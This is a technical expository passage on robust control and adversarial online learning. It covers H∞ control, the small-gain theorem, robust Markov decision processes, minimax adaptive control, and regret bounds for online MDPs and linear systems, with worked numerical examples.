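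A zero derivative is a maximum for the disturbance only if P < γ², so that increasing the disturbance further adds more to its penalty than to the controller's cost. At γ² = 2, P is also 2 and the gain is 1, so this is the limit. Below it, the disturbance can make the cost exceed the penalty by any amount, and no controller can provide the guarantee. At the limit, the controller sets u = −x and the next state is w. Each disturbance adds w² to the cost through the state and another w² through the input that removes it, so the total cost is exactly twice the disturbance's energy.

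The table shows the benefit of the extra caution. For these three gains, a disturbance does the most damage for its energy when it pushes steadily in one direction. If w = 1 in every round, the state settles at 1 divided by the gain. The last column assumes independent random disturbances with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Gain | Highest cost per unit of disturbance energy | Average cost per round under random disturbances |
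|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 3.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.823 | 2.48 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full protection almost halves the worst-case cost but raises the cost in the random case by 24%. Unlike Hedge, the controller does not need to randomise, because its cost is convex in u.

The same reasoning works when the state and the input are vectors. Karapetyan, Iannelli and Lygeros (2022), in *On the Regret of H∞ Control*, give the matrix equations, which reduce to the quadratic above in the scalar case. If a controller has a fixed linear gain and meets the guarantee, the most damaging disturbance is also a linear function of the state. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (2019) shows this using a theorem from Başar and Bernhard's book. When the equations are hard to solve, a learning algorithm can learn both the controller and the disturbance. *Robust Deterministic Policy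 Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) does this for a quadrotor.

### The small-gain theorem

Control theorists design against disturbances that react to the state because the model is always wrong. For example, a motor responds late, or friction grows faster than the model assumes. The difference between the predicted next state and the real one then acts as a disturbance that depends on what the system has been doing. The designer doesn't know the form of this error but may be able to bound its size.

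Let X, F and W be the square roots of the total energies of the state, the outside disturbance and the model error. Suppose the controlled system turns disturbances into states with a gain of at most g, and that the model error is at most h times the size of the state, so W ≤ hX. Then

X ≤ g(F + W) ≤ gF + ghX

and if gh < 1, it follows that X ≤ gF/(1 − gh). The state stays bounded whatever the error looks like in detail. This is the small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966. Chen, Ghai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification*, prove a version of it and draw the practical lesson that a controller with a small gain from disturbance to state is automatically robust to modelling errors.

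In the scalar example, the controller that subtracts 0.618x has g = 1/0.618 = 1.618, so the theorem allows any error with h below 0.618. The controller that subtracts the whole state has g = 1 and allows any h below 1. To check this, let the true system be x′ = (1 + δ)x + u, which is a model error of δx. The first controller leaves (0.382 + δ)x after each round, so the state stops shrinking when δ reaches 0.618. With the second controller, this happens when δ reaches 1. Planning for a hostile disturbance therefore increases the tolerance for model error by 62%, even though this system has no adversary.

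The theorem is also conservative. The first controller works for negative δ down to −1.38, but the theorem guarantees this only down to −0.618, because the same bound must cover errors that change sign at the worst moments. A designer who knows that the error has one sign, or changes slowly, can use that to do better.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), applied worst-case design to MDPs. They replaced each transition distribution P(· | s, a) with a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions. The planner knows the sets, and an adversary picks a member of the relevant set whenever the planner takes action a in state s. (Learning the sets during play is a separate problem.)

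Let β < 1 be a discount factor, so that a loss one round later counts β times as much. The lowest worst-case expected loss V(s) from state s satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*

V(s) = min over a of [ ℓ(s, a) + β · max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ_s′ p(s′) V(s′) ]

Without the inner maximum, this equation would be the ordinary Bellman equation for an MDP. The planner can solve it by guessing V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most β, so with β = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 passes. For many useful sets, the inner maximum is a small optimisation problem, so planning takes little more work than in an ordinary MDP.

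Consider the machine from the first section, where running it when worn costs 0.5 a day and repairing it costs 0.7. Suppose now that a repair succeeds only with probability q, and the owner knows only that q is between 0.5 and 1. A sound machine is better than a worn one, so the adversary picks q = 0.5. With β = 0.9, running a worn machine forever costs 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The policy of repairing it whenever it is worn has a cost W that satisfies

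W = 0.7 + 0.9(0.5W + 0.5 × 0.9W)

so W is 4.83, and the owner should repair. If q could be as low as 0.4, the repair policy would cost 5.15 in the worst case and the owner would never repair. That would be an expensive mistake if repairs in fact succeed nine times in ten, since the repair policy would then cost only 3.87. As with credal sets in decision theory, the recommendation depends on where somebody drew the boundary of the set.

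The robust Bellman equation relies on a condition called *rectangularity*, which means that the adversary's choice of distribution for one state and action does not restrict its choice for any other. Many real uncertainties violate this condition. Suppose a machine's oil has an unknown thickness, and the machine jams with probability θ in the cold morning and 1 − θ in the hot afternoon. If each jam costs 1, the expected daily cost is θ + (1 − θ) = 1 for every θ. A rectangular model lets the adversary pick θ = 1 in the morning and θ = 0 in the afternoon, for a cost of 2, even though the real oil has the same θ all day.

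Dropping rectangularity removes the false alarm but makes planning hard. The worst θ now depends on the whole policy, so the planner can't find it one state at a time. The best policy may also need to remember past events, since a jam in the morning is evidence about the afternoon. Even for a fixed policy, finding the worst θ means maximising a function built from products of probabilities along paths, and this function can have many local maxima. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case quickly.

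### When the adversary also chooses the system

Neither an H∞ controller nor a robust MDP planner learns from observations. An owner who has seen 900 of 1,000 repairs succeed would still plan for q = 0.5. *Minimax adaptive control* keeps the worst-case objective but lets the controller use what it observes. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) traces the idea to work on "dual control" around 1960 and credits Didinsky and Başar (1994) with its modern form as a game. In this game, the adversary picks the matrices A and B as well as the disturbances, and the controller must learn about A and B while controlling the system.

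Anders Rantzer developed a controller for the case where the true system is one of a finite list of models. *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control*, by Renganathan, Iannelli and Rantzer, describes how it works. For each model, the controller adds up the disturbance energy needed to explain the observations so far. It then applies the gain designed for the model with the smallest total. Suppose the models are x′ = 2x + u + w and x′ = −2x + u + w, and the state goes from 1 to 1.5 with no input. The first model requires w = −0.5, with energy 0.25, and the second requires w = 3.5, with energy 12.25, so the controller applies the gain designed for the first. This rule suits a game that penalizes disturbance energy, because an adversary must use that energy to make the true model look false.

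Renganathan and colleagues construct a disturbance that prevents the controller from ever identifying the system. The disturbance adds the difference between a false model's prediction and the true model's, so the observations fit the false model perfectly. This may take so much energy that it is not the adversary's best strategy. Renganathan and colleagues also prove that the controller has sublinear regret against the H∞ controller for the true system, where regret is measured by the squared distance between the two trajectories. This result is weak because it assumes that the disturbance has finite total energy. The disturbance therefore dies away and both controllers bring the state to rest, and any other controller that does this would also have sublinear regret.

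Large uncertainty also weakens the small-gain argument. Let M bound the size of A and B in a system with d dimensions. Chen and colleagues point out that the gain of any adaptive controller must grow exponentially with d in the worst case, roughly as a power of M, so the small-gain theorem allows only a tiny modelling error. They prove that an efficient algorithm with a separate input for every dimension can tolerate an error of h = 1/(12√d), or about 0.04 in four dimensions, for any M. The algorithm applies a test input along each axis in turn, large enough to swamp the disturbance, and estimates A and B from the response. The system stays stable, but it may swing violently at first because the gain from disturbance to state is still exponential in d.

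### The exact price of one unknown number

In August 2026, Ho solved a small game of this kind exactly. The system is x′ = ax + u + w, starting at 0, with |w| ≤ 1 in each round. The constant a is unknown except that it lies between −Δ and Δ. The objective is to minimise the *peak*, the largest |x| that ever occurs. If Δ is 1 or more, no fixed linear gain keeps x bounded for every a, so the controller has to learn. Ho proved that the smallest peak a controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ.

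When Δ = 5, the adversary first pushes the state from 0 to 1 or −1. The controller learns nothing about a from this, because a was multiplied by 0, so it must choose its next input without knowing whether a is 5 or −5. For any input, one of these two values, combined with another push from the adversary, sends the state to at least 6 in absolute value.

A simple controller keeps the state from ever exceeding 6 in size. It tracks the interval of values of a that are consistent with all its observations and plays u = −mx, where m is the midpoint. If the interval has length L, the next state is at most L|x|/2 + 1 in size. To reach a high peak, the adversary would need both a large state and a wide interval, but driving the state up narrows the interval. If the state goes from 1 to 6 with no input, then a must be exactly 5, and the controller can cancel its effect from then on. If the state goes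 only to 3, a lies between 2 and 4, and with m = 3 the next state is at most 4. Ho proves that L|x| in one round never exceeds L in the previous round, which was at most 10, so the peak is at most 10/2 + 1 = 6.

This works only if *a* stays constant. If the adversary could pick a new *a* every round, the peak would be unbounded for every Δ ≥ 1. That game is analogous to a rectangular set, in which the adversary's past choices don't restrict its later ones, so requiring rectangularity in this case would make a solvable problem unsolvable.

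Ho's controller is an example of *consistent model chasing*, a method that Ho, Le, Doyle and Yue proposed in 2021. One component selects a model that fits all the data and changes it only as much as new data require, while another applies a controller designed for that model. The method has general guarantees for nonlinear systems, but Ho proves exact optimality only for one-dimensional systems in which inputs are not penalized.

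Deliberate experiments do not help in this game. For Δ = 5, a controller that starts with a test input of size 1 allows a peak of at least 11, since the adversary adds its own push before the system multiplies the sum by a. A controller that experiments first and then fixes its gain also allows at least 11. If its test inputs at rest never exceed 1, the adversary can cancel each of them, and the peak is unbounded. "Optimism", a common rule that acts on the model with the lowest achievable cost among those consistent with the data, allows at least 9 if that cost includes control effort. Whether experiments help depends on how the designer scores the controller. Chen and colleagues' algorithm relies on large test inputs, and Ho notes that Rantzer found games with accumulated quadratic costs where the optimal controller does experiment.

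### Worst-case cost or regret

Hazan, Kakade and Singh (2020), in *The Nonstochastic Control Problem*, call H∞ control "overly pessimistic" because it optimises against the worst noise that could still come. They prefer regret against the best linear controller in hindsight, with each controller scored on the states it would have reached under the same disturbances. (They call this policy regret, but it holds the disturbances fixed, so it is external regret in the terms used here.)

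The system x′ = x + u + w illustrates this criticism. Suppose the disturbance w either is always 1 or alternates between 1 and −1. After the first few rounds, the cost per round is as follows.

| Gain | Constant push | Alternating push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 1 (the H∞ limit) | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.44 | 13 |

The H∞ controller incurs a loss of 2 per round in both cases. Over 10,000 rounds, its total loss is about 5,600 higher than that of the gain of 1.5 against the constant push, and 14,400 higher than that of the gain of 0.5 against the alternating one. These differences grow in proportion to T, so the controller's regret is linear. A learner with sublinear regret comes close to the better gain's average loss in either case without knowing in advance which disturbance it faces. Hazan and colleagues prove that regret of order T^(2/3) is possible even when A and B are unknown, with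 a controller that computes its inputs from estimates of past disturbances.

Karapetyan and colleagues measure the pessimism more directly by comparing the H∞ controller with one that knows all the disturbances in advance. They bound the H∞ controller's extra cost by k₁D + k₂D², where k₁ and k₂ are constants and D is the distance between the actual disturbance and the worst-case one, which the H∞ controller in effect predicts.

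A learner with low regret can keep the worst-case guarantee on average cost. If |w| ≤ 1, the gain of 1 has an average cost of at most 2 per round, so a learner with sublinear regret against it can't average much more than 2 in the long run. But after a single push of 1, the gain of 1 incurs a total cost of only 2, however long the game lasts, while a regret bound of order T^(2/3) allows an extra cost of about 464 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

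Ho objects that a regret bound does not guarantee any limit on the peak. Ho proves this by adding test inputs to the peak-optimal controller at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with sizes that grow without limit. Suppose the score counts the rounds in which |x| exceeds a threshold slightly above 1. Each test adds at most three such rounds, so regret grows only as ln T, but the state's excursions keep getting larger. The argument also works with cost |x|, which counts larger excursions more heavily. If the tests are made smaller and rarer, regret is then of order √T and the peak is still unbounded.

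A peak-optimal controller can also have regret that grows linearly with T. Let Δ = 5 and a = 1, and let the disturbance be 1/6 in the first round and 0 afterwards. The state moves to 1/6 and stays there. Every a between −5 and 5 remains consistent with what the controller sees, so the midpoint stays at 0 and the controller does nothing. A controller that knew a would remove the 1/6 at once. With cost |x|, the peak-optimal controller's regret is (T − 1)/6, or about 1,670 over 10,000 rounds. Ho presents this as evidence that regret is the wrong test of safety, but it supports Hazan and colleagues just as well, since the controller built for the worst case incurs avoidable cost under a harmless disturbance.

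Ho's examples do not show that Hazan and colleagues' algorithm is dangerous, because the algorithm relies on two assumptions that do not hold in Ho's game. It starts from a controller that already stabilises the true system, and the theorem for unknown systems assumes that an oblivious adversary fixed the disturbances before play, so the adversary cannot cancel the algorithm's random test inputs. These assumptions keep the state under control, and the regret bound adds a guarantee about average cost. The choice of criterion should depend on how much damage one large excursion would do. Average cost is a reasonable criterion for a heating bill, but a good average does not protect an aircraft that breaks up beyond a certain load.

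External regret is misleading when the disturbance is really a modelling error, which is the case the small-gain theorem was meant for. The disturbance then depends on what the controller does, just as the night operator reacted to the owner's repairs. Suppose the true system is x′ = 1.5x + u, starting at 1, and the designer models it as x′ = x + u + w. The controller with gain 0.618 has a total cost of 6.22. If the disturbances it experienced are held fixed, a gain of 1 would have had a total cost of 4.25, so the controller's regret is 1.97. But w is really 0.5x, so a controller that shrinks the state faster also shrinks the modelling error. The total cost with a gain of 1 would actually have been 2.67, which makes the shortfall 3.55.

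## Positive proofs: decision processes with adversarial losses

If the adversary controls only the losses and the transition probabilities stay fixed, a learner can provably compete with policies that would have visited other states. Its regret can grow as slowly as √T.

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005), in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, introduced this model with the example of a long road trip. The delays change while the roads stay the same, and after each leg the radio reports the delays everywhere. The learner therefore knows the transition probabilities and has full information about past losses. Their *Online Markov Decision Processes* (2009) adds the example of a shop manager who can model demand but can't predict prices.

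One could run Hedge with an expert for every policy and score each policy by its long-run average loss. Even with the billion policies in the earlier example, which had 30 states and two actions, Hedge's regret bound is only about 3,200 over a million rounds. But the learner would have to update a billion weights in every round. Its actual losses would also depend on which states its earlier policies had led it to, and Hedge's proof doesn't account for that.

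### One copy of Hedge in each state

Even-Dar and colleagues avoid the billion weights by running a separate copy of Hedge in each state. With 30 states and two actions, that takes only 60 weights. The difficulty is deciding what losses to give each copy, because in the machine example Hedge neglected repairs when it was given only each day's costs.

The solution is to use *action values*. Let J(π) be the long-run average loss of policy π. The value Q_π(s, a) is the expected total loss in excess of this average if the learner starts in state s, takes action a once, and follows π from then on. It satisfies

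Q_π(s, a) = ℓ(s, a) − J(π) + E[Q_π(s′, π)]

where s′ is the next state and Q_π(s′, π) is the value of acting there as π does. An owner who always runs the machine pays 0.5 a day once it is worn, so running a worn machine has value 0. Repairing it costs 0.2 more than the average today and saves 0.5 tomorrow, when the machine is sound, so its value is −0.3. A copy of Hedge that receives these values shifts towards repairing.

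Now take a second policy π′, and let d_π′(s) be the share of time it spends in state s in the long run. Average the equation above over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The left side becomes the average of Q_π(s, π′), and the first two terms on the right become J(π′) − J(π). The next state s′ is again distributed according to d_π′, since these long-run shares do not change from one round to the next. Rearranging gives the *performance-difference identity*:

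J(π′) − J(π) = Σ_s d_π′(s) [Q_π(s, π′) − Q_π(s, π)]

The machine is worn on half of all days under the policy that repairs it whenever it is worn. The identity therefore gives the policy's advantage over always running as half of 0.3, or 0.15 a day, which matches the difference between 0.5 and 0.35.

When the losses change over time, the identity holds separately for each round's loss function. Let π_t be the learner's policy in round t, and write J_t and Q_t for the average losses and for the values of π_t under that round's losses. For any fixed policy π, summing over rounds gives

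Σ_t [J_t(π_t) − J_t(π)] = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_t [Q_t(s, π_t) − Q_t(s, π)]

The inner sum is the regret of the copy of Hedge in state s. The weight d_π(s) can be taken outside that sum because neither π nor the transition probabilities change. The weights add up to 1, so the total is no larger than the largest regret of any copy, however many states there are. Every copy must update in every round, even when the learner is in another state, so the learner needs to know the transition probabilities and see all the losses.

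### Mixing or fixed episodes

The last equation uses the long-run average loss of the learner's current policy, but the learner has only just adopted that policy, and its state still reflects older ones. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore assume *mixing*, meaning that the effect of the starting state fades under any policy. In each round, the difference between any two probability distributions over states is multiplied by at most e^(−1/τ), where τ is called the mixing time.

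The proof uses mixing in two places. First, it keeps the action values below 3τ, since the effect of one unusual action soon fades. Second, it ensures that the learner's state distribution stays close to the long-run distribution of its current policy. Hedge changes its probabilities by at most √(ln A / t) in round t, where A is the number of actions, so the policies from which the learner's state still carries traces are all similar to the current one. The gap between the two distributions is at most 2τ²√(ln A / t), plus a term that quickly vanishes. Together, these steps bound the average regret per round by

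(8τ² + 3τ)√(ln A / T) + 4τ/T

The original machine doesn't satisfy the assumption. If the owner repairs it whenever it is worn, it alternates between sound and worn, so a machine that started sound is never in the same state as one that started worn. If one repair in ten fails, the machine mixes, with τ ≈ 9.5, and the bound is about 624/√T per round. After a million rounds the bound is still 0.62, which is more than the 0.5 a day that an owner loses by never repairing a worn machine. It takes almost four billion rounds to fall to 0.01. The theorem shows that regret grows as √T, but the guarantee has little practical value in this example.

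Mixing is not needed if the state resets after every H steps, because policies from earlier episodes do not affect the current one. Action values also cannot exceed H. *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation* (Yu and Sra, 2019) proves the identity for this case by changing one policy into another a step at a time. Each change affects the expected loss by the difference in action values at that step, weighted by the probability that the new policy reaches each state. Combining this with Hedge's bound limits the regret over K episodes with A actions to H²√(K ln A / 2). With 10 steps, two actions and a million episodes, that is about 59,000, or 0.06 per episode, where the loss in each episode can be as high as 10.

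### Learning the probabilities of visits

Zimin and Neu (2013) took a different route for episodes. Instead of choosing a policy directly, their learner chooses an *occupancy measure*, which lists the probability of visiting each state and taking each action there. Given these probabilities, the expected loss of an episode is a simple weighted sum:

expected loss = Σ q(s, a) ℓ(s, a)

where q(s, a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a. States at different steps count as different states.

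For an example, suppose that each episode lasts two days and starts with a worn machine. A repair works with probability 0.9, and the owner always runs a sound machine. Let a be the probability that he repairs the machine on Monday, and r the probability that he repairs it on Tuesday if it is still worn. The machine is worn on Tuesday with probability 1 − 0.9a, so the expected cost contains the product (1 − 0.9a)r and is not linear in a and r. But let c stand for this product, which is the probability that the machine is worn on Tuesday and the owner repairs it. With the usual costs of 0.5 for running a worn machine and 0.7 for a repair, the expected cost is

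1 − 0.25a + 0.2c

If the adversary raises the price of a Monday repair to 1 in some week, the expected cost becomes 1 + 0.05a + 0.2c. The expected cost remains linear in a and c whatever prices the adversary sets.

The possible pairs also stay the same. They satisfy 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 − 0.9a, so they form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). These corners are the four deterministic policies. A linear function has its lowest value at a corner, so one of the four is the best fixed policy in hindsight for any sequence of costs.

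The learner can turn any point back into a policy by division. At (0.5, 0.5), the owner repairs the machine on Monday half the time. The machine is worn on Tuesday with probability 0.55, so he repairs it when worn with probability 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. At the usual costs, this policy costs 0.975, halfway between the policy that repairs only on Tuesday, which costs 1.2, and the one that repairs only on Monday, which costs 0.75. Averaging the values of r instead would give r = 0.5 and a cost of 0.93. The cost is therefore not linear in the policy's probabilities, which makes them awkward variables for a linear method.

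In larger problems, the possible occupancy measures form a *polytope*, a many-dimensional figure with flat sides. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1 at every step, and the probability of entering a state must equal the probability of leaving it. The task is *online linear optimisation*, in which the learner repeatedly chooses a point in the polytope and then sees the linear loss. Zimin and Neu's algorithm, O-REPS, multiplies each q(s, a) by exp(−ηℓ(s, a)), as Hedge does with its weights. The result usually lies outside the polytope, so the algorithm moves it to the nearest point inside, measuring distance by relative entropy. With one state and one step, O-REPS is the same as Hedge.

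### When the learner does not know the transitions

The figure in the example depends on the 0.9 chance that a repair works. If the learner doesn't know this probability, it doesn't know which points are possible. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) solves this by having the learner estimate the transition probabilities as it plays.

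Their algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Around the observed frequencies, it draws a *confidence set* of transition probabilities that are still plausible. If an action has been tried N times in a state, the set contains every distribution whose total distance from the observed one is at most

√(2m ln(K|X|A/δ) / N)

where m is the number of possible next states, |X| is the number of states over all steps, and δ is the chance that the true probabilities ever fall outside the set. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 Monday repairs have worked in a run of 10,000 episodes, with δ = 0.05. The set then allows any success rate from 0.78 to 1. The algorithm recalculates the set whenever the number of visits to some state and action has doubled.

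The learner now chooses from all occupancy measures that fit some model in the confidence set, so it can assume that repairs always work if that lowers its expected loss. The robust planner of the previous section would instead assume the worst case in the same set, a success rate of 0.78. Optimism suits a learner because acting on an overestimate tends to correct it. A learner that overestimates how often repairs work will make more of them and see some fail, whereas one that is too pessimistic to ever repair the machine gets no evidence that repairs work.

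Errors in the model still add to the learner's regret, because its policy visits states with different probabilities in the real MDP than in the model it chose. Rosenberg and Mansour bound the total added regret. The learner soon learns the transition probabilities of the states it visits often, and errors elsewhere have little effect on its loss. With full information, the regret is at most of order H|X|√(AK), up to logarithmic factors.

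### Bandit feedback

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the losses along the path it took. Exp3 handles missing losses by dividing each observed loss by the probability of observing it. In an MDP, this is the probability of reaching the state and taking the action, which depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, divide instead by an *upper occupancy bound*, the largest probability of the visit under any model in the confidence set. They also add a small constant to the denominator to keep the estimates from becoming too large. Suppose the owner repairs the machine on Monday with probability 0.5. The true chance that it is sound on Tuesday is 0.45, but if repair success rates up to 1 are still plausible, the upper bound is 0.5. If running a sound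 machine costs 0.6 that week, the estimate is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when the machine is sound and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.54, slightly below the true loss of 0.6.

The error is always an underestimate as long as the confidence set contains the true model. Underestimating losses makes uncertain states look attractive, so the learner visits them and improves its estimates. An earlier algorithm by Rosenberg and Mansour divided by the visit probability in the learner's current model, which could be too high or too low. They could prove only that its regret grows no faster than K^(3/4), which is about 32 times as large as √K over a million episodes.

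Jin and colleagues also needed a tighter confidence set, so theirs limits the probability of each next state separately, with narrower limits for states that rarely follow. If 10,000 of 100,000 repairs have failed in a run of a million episodes, the older set leaves the failure rate uncertain by about 0.014 either way, and the new one by about 0.010. The difference is small here, but with many states the tighter set removes a factor of |X| from the bound they could prove.

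The table gives the rates for episodes and omits constants and logarithms. The example has 10 steps per episode, five states at each step, two actions and a million episodes, so the largest possible total loss is 10 million.

| Transitions | Feedback | Regret at most of order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Full information | H√K | 10,000 |
| Known | Bandit | √(H\|X\|AK) | 32,000 |
| Unknown | Full information | H\|X\|√(AK) | 707,000 |
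| Unknown | Bandit | H\|X\|√(AK) | 707,000 |

Jin and colleagues attribute the first two rates to Zimin and Neu and the third to Rosenberg and Mansour, and they prove the fourth themselves. When the transitions are unknown, seeing all the losses does not improve the proven rate, because the regret from learning the transitions dominates. Even an algorithm that sees all the losses cannot do better than order H√(|X|AK) in this case. This lower bound is 100,000 in the example, which is smaller than the proven rate by a factor of √|X|, or about 7.

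Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, state the fourth rate as √(H³S²AK), where S is the largest number of states at any one step, and call it the best existing result. But with S states at each of H steps, |X| is about HS, so Jin and colleagues' theorem gives √(H⁴S²AK), which is larger by a factor of √H but has the same dependence on K.

Under bandit feedback, regret can grow faster in continuing play, which has no resets, than in episodic play. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound of order T^(2/3) for continuing play with deterministic transitions when policies are not assumed to mix.

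### Large state spaces

A bound that grows with |X| is useless when there are too many states to visit. Work on *function approximation* tries to replace the number of states with some smaller measure of complexity. In a *linear mixture MDP*, for example, the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known functions, and the learner only has to find the weights. *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown* (2024) proves regret of order

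d√(H|X|³K) + √(H|X|AK)

for bandit feedback and unknown transitions, up to logarithms. The second term is the rate for known transitions, so the first is the price of not knowing them. It doesn't contain the number of actions, but it still grows with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than Jin and colleagues' rate only if d²|X| is less than HA, which requires many actions and very few weights.

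Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments*, study much more general classes of models. They prove that when transitions are fixed and the set of possible reward functions is convex, learning with adversarial rewards takes essentially as much data as learning with rewards drawn from a fixed distribution. Convexity means that the average of two possible reward functions is also possible, so an adversary that switches between them at random looks, on average, like an environment the learner already had to handle.

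The algorithm searches for the transition model and the best fixed policy together, without estimating the changing rewards. The regret bound includes the logarithm of the number of model-policy pairs. The 2^50 deterministic policies in the table's example add only about 35 to that logarithm. But in each round the algorithm must solve a minimax problem over distributions on policies, models and comparison policies. The theorem therefore shows that enough information is available to learn, but leaves open whether a computer could use it in a reasonable time.

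### Why fixed transitions matter

These proofs work because the adversary cannot influence which states a fixed policy would have visited. The learner can therefore evaluate a policy it never played by applying the recorded losses to that policy's state distribution. Bhatia and Sridharan's general theory uses the same idea of a *counterfactual loss*, and they list regret bounds for online MDPs among the results it recovers.

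If the transitions change, low regret in every state no longer guarantees low regret overall. Suppose the copy of Hedge in one state has regret of 100 over the odd-numbered episodes and −100 over the even-numbered ones, so its total regret is 0. If the comparison policy reaches that state only in the odd-numbered episodes, the learner's regret from that state is 100. Yu and Sra claimed √K regret with changing transitions, but a lower bound they later published with Tian and Wang contradicts the claim. Their proof of the claim used a sum of regrets over states. The weights in that sum vary between episodes, so bounding each copy's total regret does not bound the sum.

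Fixed transitions are sufficient for low regret but not always necessary. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári, 2013) proves √T regret against an oblivious adversary that chooses both the losses and the transitions. The proof assumes that every policy mixes quickly under every transition model the adversary may use, and that the learner sees the losses and the transition model after each round. The learner can then calculate the state distribution that any other policy would have produced. The algorithm keeps a weight for every policy, so it is efficient only when the policy class is small.

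Jin and colleagues allow the adversary to choose each episode's losses after seeing everything that happened in earlier episodes. In the machine example, their theorem would cover a night operator who raises the next week's bill after studying the owner's repairs, but not one who also leaves the machine worn. For the first operator, the theorem bounds only external regret, which treats the bills as fixed even though different repairs could have changed them.

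## Positive proofs: linear systems under arbitrary disturbances

In a linear dynamical system, the adversary can change the states that a fixed policy would have visited. If the sun adds a degree to the room's temperature, it does so whichever controller is running. But all the adversary can do is add w to the next state, and a learner that knows A and B can calculate afterwards exactly what it added:

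w_t = x_{t+1} − A x_t − B u_t

The learner can then simulate any other controller on the same disturbances and compute the loss it would have incurred. The recovered disturbances make this comparison possible, as fixed transition probabilities did in MDPs with adversarial losses.

Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, turned this calculation into a regret bound. In each round, the adversary picks a disturbance of limited size and a convex cost function of the state and the input. The learner sees the cost function only after it has acted. It competes with the best linear controller in hindsight, u = −kx, where the gain k is a matrix if x and u are vectors. Bounds for MDPs are of little use for this problem because they grow with the number of states, and dividing a four-dimensional state space into a grid with 100 points along each dimension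 gives 100 million states.

### Learning weights instead of a gain

The obvious method is to adjust k a little after each round in whichever direction would have lowered the cost. This is reliable if the cost is convex in k, but it isn't. In the system x′ = x + u + w, a gain of k multiplies the old state by 1 − k in every round, so

x_{t+1} = w_t + (1 − k)w_{t−1} + (1 − k)²w_{t−2} + …

Suppose the state starts at 0 and the first three disturbances are 1, 0 and −0.25. The state in round 4 is then (1 − k)² − 0.25. If the cost in that round is x², gains of k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 both give a cost of 0, but the gain halfway between them gives a cost of 0.0625. The cost is therefore not convex in k, because a convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

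Agarwal and colleagues avoid the powers with a *disturbance-action policy*. They fix one gain K that keeps the system stable and learn weights on the last H disturbances:

u_t = −Kx_t + m₁w_{t−1} + m₂w_{t−2} + … + m_H w_{t−H}

With K = 1 in the example, the first term removes the old state completely, and the next state is

x_{t+1} = w_t + m₁w_{t−1} + m₂w_{t−2} + … + m_H w_{t−H}

The state and the input are both linear in the weights, so any convex cost of either is also convex in the weights. A controller with gain k corresponds to the weights m_i = (1 − k)^i, so the new class still contains the old one, except that it omits the weights beyond H.

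| Controller | First three weights | State in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0 |
| Gain 1.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | 0 |
| Average of the two gains | 0, 0, 0 | −0.25 |
| Average of the two sets of weights | 0, 0.25, 0 | 0 |

No fixed gain produces the weights in the last row. The larger class can also outperform every fixed gain. Under a constant push of 1, a gain of k leaves the state at 1/k, and stability requires k below 2, so the state always settles above 0.5. With m₁ = −1 and all other weights 0, each input subtracts the last push, which cancels the next one because the push is constant, and the state settles at 0.

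The number of weights the learner needs, H, depends on how quickly the benchmark controllers remove disturbances. If disturbances are at most 1 in size, 14 weights are enough to reproduce the states of the controller with gain 0.5 to within 0.0001. The controller with gain 0.1, which leaves 0.9 of the state after each round, requires 109 weights. In general, if the effect of a disturbance is multiplied by at most 1 − γ each round, H must be of order (ln T)/γ.

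### Online convex optimisation with memory

The learner changes its weights as it plays, so the current state depends on weights it no longer uses. With K = 0.5 instead of 1, the weights it used j rounds earlier would still have 0.5^j of their effect. If z_t is the list of weights in round t, the loss is a function f_t(z_{t−H}, …, z_t) of the last H + 1 lists, apart from a small remainder. Anava, Hazan and Mannor (2015) had already developed a method for such losses, known as *online convex optimisation with memory*.

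The learner proceeds as if it had always used its present weights. It computes the loss f̃_t(z) = f_t(z, …, z) that a fixed list z would have caused, and takes a step of *online gradient descent*,

z_{t+1} = z_t − η g_t

where g_t is the gradient of f̃_t at z_t. If the step leaves the set of allowed weights, the learner moves to the nearest point in the set.

To see why this works, let z* be the best fixed list, D the diameter of the allowed set, and G the largest possible gradient. One step changes the squared distance to z* by at most −2η g_t·(z_t − z*) + η²G². Convexity implies that g_t·(z_t − z*) is at least f̃_t(z_t) − f̃_t(z*). Whenever the learner does worse than z*, the step therefore pulls it towards z*, apart from an overshoot of at most η²G². The squared distance starts at D² or less and cannot become negative, so the regret on the losses f̃_t is at most

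D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

The squared distance plays the same role here as the sum of weights in the proof for Hedge.

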